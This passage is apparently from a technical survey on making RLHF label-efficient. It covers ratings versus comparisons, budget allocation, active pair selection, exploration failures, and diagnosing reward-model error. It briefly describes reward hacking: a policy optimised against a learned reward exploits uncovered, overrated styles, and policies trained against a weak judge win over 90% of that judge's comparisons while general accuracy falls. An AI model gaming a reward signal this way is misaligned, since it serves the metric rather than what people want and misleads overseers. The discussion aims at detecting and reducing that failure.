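In their model, a response with true reward r receives an average rating h(r). The function h can distort the scale, but better responses still get higher ratings on average. The noise is symmetric, but it can have heavy tails and can depend on r. Their main example is h(r) = r² for rewards between 0 and 1, which describes a harsh rater who rates mediocre work lower than it deserves.

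Under this bias, rewards of 0 and 0.1 receive average ratings of 0 and 0.01. Detecting a true gap of g near the bottom of the scale requires detecting a rating gap of g², so the regret falls only as n^(−1/4), even when the data cover every response. Halving the regret takes 16 times as many ratings. At the top of the scale, the same bias makes gaps easier to detect, because rewards of 0.9 and 1 receive average ratings of 0.81 and 1. The slow rate is therefore a worst case, and it matters most where h is nearly flat. A rater who gave every good response almost full marks would cause the same problem at the top.

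Heavy-tailed noise can do more harm. Ji and colleagues construct a problem in which a pessimistic method that is given only the variance of the ratings has constant regret no matter how many ratings it uses, even though the best policy's density ratio is at most 2. The method fails because responses with few ratings sometimes have averages too high for the penalty to offset. Giving the method the full noise distribution fixes this, as does using a bounded rating scale, such as 1 to 7. On a bounded scale, no single rating can be extreme, so standard confidence bounds apply.

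For comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry without bias, pessimistic maximum likelihood has regret of order 1/√n. This result favours comparisons partly because it assumes that only the raters are biased. When Ji and colleagues apply the same bias h to both kinds of feedback, the advantage disappears. According to their Theorem 5, if there are two responses with average ratings between 0 and 1, the number of ratings needed to find the better one is less than 0.25σ² times the number of comparisons needed, where σ is the standard deviation of the rating noise. Ratings would then be more efficient whenever σ is at most 2, which is twice the length of the scale.

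A direct large-sample calculation gives a stricter threshold. For normal noise and closely matched responses, ratings need about σ² times as many labels as comparisons, so they need fewer only when σ is below 1. This σ is in units of Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose the rating scale spans 5 such units. If the noise in a rating is a quarter of the scale, σ is 1.25 and ratings need 1.6 times as many labels as comparisons. If it is a tenth of the scale, σ is 0.5 and they need a quarter as many. A comparison also requires reading two responses, so when reading takes most of the labeller's time, ratings take less time in total up to a σ of about 1.4.

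Comparisons are more useful than ratings when raters differ in how harsh they are, because anything a rater adds to both scores cancels. In ratings from many people, these differences add to σ unless the analysis corrects for each rater. Ratings are more useful when one response is much better than the other, because a comparison with a nearly certain outcome provides little information.

Before choosing a format, a developer can measure σ by having several people rate the same responses and then compare them in pairs. The ratings give the noise as a fraction of the scale, and the win rates convert the scale into units of reward.

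## When more comparisons are worth buying

A developer who can afford more labels must choose which responses people compare. More comparisons drawn from the same μ reduce only the statistical error, which falls as 1/√n. Comparisons of responses the data do not yet cover reduce the coverage term. Neither removes the error that arises when the reward class does not contain r*, or a bias the labellers share.

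### A worked example

Consider a fixed policy with a regret bound of

6/√n + p,

where p is the probability that it gives a response the data do not cover. This is the additive bound for rewards between 0 and 1, with the 6 standing for everything that multiplies 1/√n. Suppose p is 0.05. The developer can double the dataset with comparisons from μ, or buy the same number of comparisons of uncovered responses, which would cut p to 0.01.

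| Comparisons so far | Current bound | After doubling the same data | After labelling uncovered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The two options are equally good at about 1,900 comparisons. Beyond that point, ordinary comparisons lose value quickly. An extra thousand lowers the bound by 0.056 when the developer already has 1,000, but by only 0.003 at 10,000. The targeted purchase may also be cheaper than the table assumes, because covering a few missing kinds of response might take 1,000 labels rather than 10,000.

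The example ignores reward error on the newly covered responses. If that error averaged 0.19, the 4% of probability that the new labels cover would add only 0.008 to the bound. The example also holds the policy fixed, which is a more serious simplification. In practice the developer retrains the policy, and the optimiser may find another overrated style that the data do not cover, which raises p again. Labels on one string of cheerful filler lower the learned reward of other filler only if the reward model gives both similar features. Targeted labels are therefore worth more alongside a penalty or a pessimistic method, or when the developer buys new ones after each round of training.

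Comparisons that extend coverage can also reveal an error that more labels won't fix. For example, labels on long summaries stop the earlier length-only reward model from overrating them, but the model then gives summaries of every length the same score. To fix this, the developer needs a larger reward class.

### Dividing money between labels and unlabelled data

For robots and other agents, part of the regret comes from not knowing what their actions do, and unlabelled recordings reduce that part. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, study a learner that has N recorded trajectories without rewards and can ask a person K queries, each a comparison of two trajectories. Their Theorem 4 bounds the expected regret, up to a constant factor, by

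h · √( C · log(N·V·P)/N ) + √( κ · h · d_E · log(K·M)/K ).

- h is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99.
- C measures how much errors in estimated values can grow in moving from the recordings to the target policy.
- V, P and M are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and reward differences.
- d_E is the Eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which the earlier ones never settle the next.
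- κ is large when some comparisons are nearly certain, as before.

More comparisons leave the first term unchanged, and more recordings barely affect the second. Pace and colleagues express this as the number of comparisons needed to reach a total regret of t, which is proportional to 1/(t − t₀)², where t₀ is the regret due to the learned model of the environment alone. For a target of 0.20, lowering t₀ from 0.15 to 0.10 cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter. In a small simulated problem, they confirmed that a larger set of recordings reduced the number of comparisons needed.

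The best division of a budget follows from minimising a/√N + b/√K when each trajectory costs c_N and each comparison costs c_K. At the optimum, a little more money must lower both terms equally. An extra unit of money spent on recordings lowers the first term by a/(2c_N · N^(3/2)), and the same unit spent on comparisons lowers the second by b/(2c_K · K^(3/2)). Setting these equal gives

K/N = ( b·c_N / (a·c_K) )^(2/3).

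With a budget of B, the smallest possible bound is (a^(2/3) · c_N^(1/3) + b^(2/3) · c_K^(1/3))^(3/2)/√B. Suppose a = b = 6, a trajectory costs one cent, a comparison costs a dollar and the budget is $10,000. Buying about 8,200 comparisons and 177,000 trajectories gives the smallest bound, 0.080. Spending $5,000 on each would give 0.093.

At the optimum, each term's share of the bound equals its share of the spending, which here is 82% for the comparisons. A developer who spends 82% of the money on labels should move some of it to unlabelled data if the label term makes up only half of the bound. For language models, the first term would describe prompts and sampled responses, as in the sampling error that Tang and colleagues bounded.

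Labels can be a small share of the data because a learner reuses them. In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024), each phase of the algorithm collects a batch of comparisons and fits a reward. It then runs many policy updates on that fixed estimate, each with its own simulated trajectories. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people judged fewer than 1% of an agent's interactions.

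### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

A comparison is useful to the extent that its result is uncertain and would change the policy. In the earlier dataset, with 9,900 comparisons about accuracy and 100 about brevity, another 100 about brevity would cut the standard error of the brevity weight from 0.21 to 0.15, while another 100 about accuracy would cut the standard error of the accuracy weight by half a percent. But the extra brevity comparisons wouldn't help if every policy under consideration writes equally brief summaries.

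Researchers disagree about whether to prefer pairs of responses that are close in quality or far apart. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative because they are the most ambiguous, and reports better reward-model accuracy and best-of-N results than existing selection rules. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) instead selects pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

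Both can be right, because the most informative gap depends on whether the feature difference is held fixed. In a linear reward model, a comparison's information about the weights is proportional to σ′(gap) times the square of the feature difference. With the feature difference fixed, a tie is most informative, because σ′ is largest at zero. But two responses often tie because they are nearly identical, and comparing them then gives little information. If the gap grows in proportion to the feature difference, the information is proportional to σ′(gap) · gap², which is largest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

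Melikidze and colleagues drew candidate responses from 30 language models and trained a reward model with an ensemble of output heads, whose spread measures uncertainty. One of their rules takes two random draws from the resulting distribution over rewards and pairs the response that scores highest in one draw with the response that scores lowest in the other. Across benchmarks for reward models and for trained policies, their rules matched or beat standard ways of building datasets while using as little as a sixth of the annotated data. Part of the saving comes from annotating two responses per prompt instead of the four in the popular UltraFeedback recipe. They also tested a rule that needs no labels, which pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, on the assumption that the larger model's response is better. This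 worked for DPO but not for other uses of the data.

Choosing pairs by uncertainty about the reward can also select queries from parts of the task that no good policy visits. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing ten queries on seven simulated robot tasks, with the same policy training each time. Averaged over the tasks, the score was 58 with random queries, 57 with queries on which reward models disagreed, and 83 with their own rule. Their rule trains a value function for each of several reward models, to estimate a trajectory's long-run return, and picks the pair whose difference in value varies most across the models. The value functions help to avoid queries about parts of the task that don't matter to a good policy.

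Those scores came partly from offline training, which keeps a policy close to its recordings. On another set of seven tasks that partly overlaps with the first, a policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere averaged 37, compared with 60 for the full method. On a pushing task the scores were 57.5 and 59.1, so the labels made almost no difference there. The theorem does not explain the success of ten queries, because with a discount factor of 0.99, total rewards can reach 100 and κ can be as large as e^100.

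Pace and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about which comparisons to request. Their method keeps the policies that could still be best given the labels so far, simulates trajectories from the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, and asks for comparisons of those trajectories. Their bound then no longer depends on the coverage coefficient for the reward. Choosing uncertain pairs from the recordings instead may not improve the bound at all. Coming within 20 points of the best return in a grid world took 105 queries with random pairs, 66 with uncertain pairs and 49 with simulated trajectories. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, uncertain pairs took 642 queries and simulated trajectories 225.

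### Labelling the current policy's responses

Asking people to compare responses from the current policy moves μ towards the policy, which lowers p directly. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using up to 200,000 prompts and one comparison per prompt. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices, made the comparisons in place of human labellers. The paper tested four schemes.

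1. Offline: all compared responses come from the starting model.
2. Periodic: after every 25,600 comparisons, they retrain the policy and draw the next responses from it.
3. Online: the reward model and the policy change after every 64 comparisons.
4. Online with exploration: for each prompt the policy writes 16 responses, and the labeller sees the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across 100 reward heads.

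The fourth scheme needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that the offline scheme reached with 200,000. In one example of the selection, the policy was asked whether a comment was positive or negative. Its responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but labeling that pair would have provided no useful information. The most uncertain pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

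Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons collected with exploration would match a billion offline ones. That projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they collected. It implies that the number of offline comparisons needed grows roughly as the number needed with exploration raised to the power 2.2. A slowing offline curve is consistent with the additive bound and with the √(log n) growth that Aouad and colleagues found for best-of-N, but the exponent is much less certain.

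Online training also needed a fix unrelated to labels. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each response's training signal. They could not get competitive results when they updated the policy without a reward model.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from choosing pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs of the current policy's responses with actively chosen pairs, using online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that the current policy's responses are already close to what the policy needs to learn from. In the bound, random on-policy pairs have already made p small, so selection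 can improve only the statistical term.

Their selection rule may also be weak, because it doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward. It picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Active selection did sometimes prevent a collapse in accuracy on general benchmarks. In harmlessness training with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, random selection lowered this accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while active selection left it unchanged.

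A slow selection rule is more likely to save money when labels are expensive. Suppose random selection costs one cent of computing per comparison, and active selection, which is slower, costs 20 cents. If a human label costs a dollar, active selection saves money when it reduces the number of comparisons by at least 16%. If a language model supplies the label for one cent, the reduction has to be at least 91%.

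| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Current policy's responses, uncertain pairs | Under 20,000 comparisons match 200,000 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs with a large predicted gap | As good with as little as a sixth of the annotations |
| Oh and colleagues | Chosen instead of random pairs, both from the current policy | No consistent gain |
| Pace and colleagues, grid world | Simulated trajectories of plausible policies | 49 queries instead of 105 |
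| Yang and colleagues, seven robot tasks | Pairs whose values are uncertain | Score of 83 instead of 58 from ten queries |

All three language-model experiments used models as labellers. Human labellers are slower and less consistent, and some of the most uncertain pairs may be hard for them to judge, so the gains per human label could be smaller.

### Deciding when to ask

A learner can also skip comparisons whose result it can predict. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) gives an algorithm in which the learner draws random reward models from its current uncertainty and asks for a label only if their predictions for a pair differ by more than a threshold. Over T rounds, total regret grows as T^(1−s) and the number of labels as T^(2s), where the developer chooses s between 0 and ½ by setting the threshold.

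With a million rounds and s = ¼, this gives an average regret of about 0.03 for 1,000 labels, ignoring constants. With s = ½, the average regret is 0.001 and the learner may request a label in every round. In both cases an average regret of t takes 1/t² labels, the usual rate, so extra rounds without labels do not change the number of labels needed.

Wu and Sun compare one trajectory from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. As a policy becomes more certain, two of its own responses become nearly identical, so comparing them is uninformative. Using a trajectory from the older policy provides some contrast.

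### When exploration asks the wrong questions

On-policy labelling finds good responses only if the policy sometimes writes them. Several methods encourage this through optimism, which means favouring reward functions that fit the data but give the best policy a high value. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proved that three such methods can waste an exponential number of comparisons.

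Suppose response A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, and π_ref gives each with probability 1/3. VPO draws both compared responses from the current policy and measures optimism relative to a fixed policy, which here mostly gives A. With probability 4/9, the first comparison does not include A. The reward gap between A and the others is then unknown, and because VPO is optimistic, it assigns A the lowest possible reward and B or C the highest. The next policy gives A with probability at most e^(−R/β), where R is the reward range. The next comparison therefore almost certainly does not include A either, and the gap remains unknown.

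With probability at least 0.16, the penalised regret stays above ½ for e^(R/β)/2 rounds. For R = 1, that is about 11,000 comparisons at β = 0.1 and about 240 million at β = 0.05.

Drawing one response from the current policy and the other from π_ref, as XPO and SELM do in effect, avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are now 0, 10 and 8, and π_ref produces B and C with probability 1/10,000 each. Nearly every comparison is then between A and either B or C, and A almost always loses. These are the near-certain comparisons that made γ small, and they never show that B is better than C. With probability at least 1/64, the regret stays above 0.01 for 10,000 rounds.

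Li and Yan instead compare the current policy's response with the previous policy's, as Wu and Sun do, and measure optimism relative to the current policy. Total regret then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factor. At β = 0.1, halving the average regret takes 4.3 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times under the usual rate. The guarantee covers a single prompt and contains the square of the number of possible responses, so it is of little use for estimating how many comparisons a language model needs. The two failures are a better guide to practice. A developer can check whether the compared pairs include the responses whose relative quality is still unknown.

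Exploration bonuses that average over the current policy's responses are hard to estimate from few comparisons, and the policy may abandon promising responses too early. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) instead computes the bonus from past comparisons. It gives a regret bound that is smaller on easier problems and reports better sample efficiency than strong existing methods.

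### Reusing imperfect reward models

Developers often have reward models from other tasks, languages or teams. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* uses them to decide which responses people should compare. It trains a policy on each existing reward model and collects responses from the policy that seems best. People still label every comparison, so errors in the old reward models do not enter the new one.

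The method relies on a property of the KL penalty. Let C be the average density ratio of the penalised optimum π_β to some candidate policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then

C ≤ 1 + k · (penalised regret of the candidate)/β,

where k is of order e^(2R/β). A candidate with a small penalised regret must therefore cover π_β well. For R = 1 and β = 1, k is 9.3, and a candidate with a penalised regret of 0.05 has a C of at most 1.5. At β = 0.1 the same regret guarantees only that C is below 240 million. Without a penalty there is no guarantee at all, since two policies can always give different responses of almost equal quality.

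If the best policy from W old reward models has a penalised regret of Δ, the old models help most during roughly the first W²/Δ² comparisons. For four reward models and Δ = 0.1, that is 1,600 comparisons, ignoring constants. After that, better responses come from a policy that the algorithm trains pessimistically on all comparisons so far and includes as a candidate from the start. In the long run, the growth of regret no longer depends on the complexity of the policy class. One weakness is that the second response in each pair comes from π_ref, the pairing that failed in Li and Yan's example.

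An old reward model that yields a policy with a regret of 0.10 is worth at most the number of comparisons needed to reach that regret from scratch. The worked example's bound of 6/√n gives a rough estimate of 3,600 comparisons.

A practical version replaces value estimates with estimates of win rates against the current policy. The paper reports that this version improves DPO, IPO and XPO on news summarisation, in tests that used an 80-million-parameter model and a reward model in place of people.

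Having a model produce the labels saves more money but adds labeller error. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, to label the remaining pairs. When four people judged 250 pairs of responses, policies trained with IPO on the probe's labels beat policies trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, policies trained on the probe's labels lost to those trained on the original labels but clearly beat those trained on random labels. The paper finds that DPO is the most sensitive to label noise.

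### Which term dominates

Nobody can observe the terms of the bound separately, but some measurements distinguish them.

| Sign | Likely cause | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on separate halves of the data disagree about the policy | Too few comparisons | Good when they disagree; agreement proves little |
| r̂ predicts labels on data from μ well but is overconfident on the policy's own responses | Poor coverage | Good, with a few hundred fresh labels |
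| A larger reward model predicts held-out labels better from the same data | Reward class too small | Moderate, because a larger model may also learn more from each label |
| Experts consistently reject what labellers prefer | Labeller bias | Good, if the experts do not share the bias |
| High KL divergence from π_ref | Poor coverage | Weak, because KL can miss rare responses and μ may differ from π_ref |
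| Rising win rate according to the judge used in training | None in particular | Very poor |

Oh and colleagues give an example of the last row, in which policies trained against a weak judge often won more than 90% of the comparisons scored by that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

Measuring r̂'s accuracy on the policy's own responses requires fresh labels. That accuracy may be low only because the responses are close in quality, so it should be compared with the accuracy r̂ predicts for the same pairs. If r̂ predicts 75% accuracy on 400 pairs and its measured accuracy is 65%, the gap is about four standard errors.

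For a more complete test, one can split the comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, and train a policy against the first model only. Suppose the first model predicts that the policy beats π_ref 75% of the time, the second predicts 70%, and people prefer the policy 60% of the time. The 5-point gap between the two models comes mostly from noise in the first half of the labels, which the policy exploited, and more comparisons from μ should reduce it. The 10-point gap between the second model and people comes mostly from errors that both models share, because the data lack coverage or the reward class is too small. More of the same data would probably leave most of that gap. The test cannot detect a bias that the people share with the original labellers, and it somewhat overstates noise because each model is trained on only half of the data.

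A developer can run a pilot to test which comparisons are worth buying. The developer spends the same amount on a small batch of ordinary comparisons and a batch of comparisons between the current policy's responses, trains a policy with each, and asks people to compare the two policies' responses. With 500 judgements, the standard error of the win rate is 2.2 percentage points, so the pilot can detect only fairly large differences. Training runs also vary, sometimes as widely as those that collapsed in Oh and colleagues' experiments, so each batch needs several runs.
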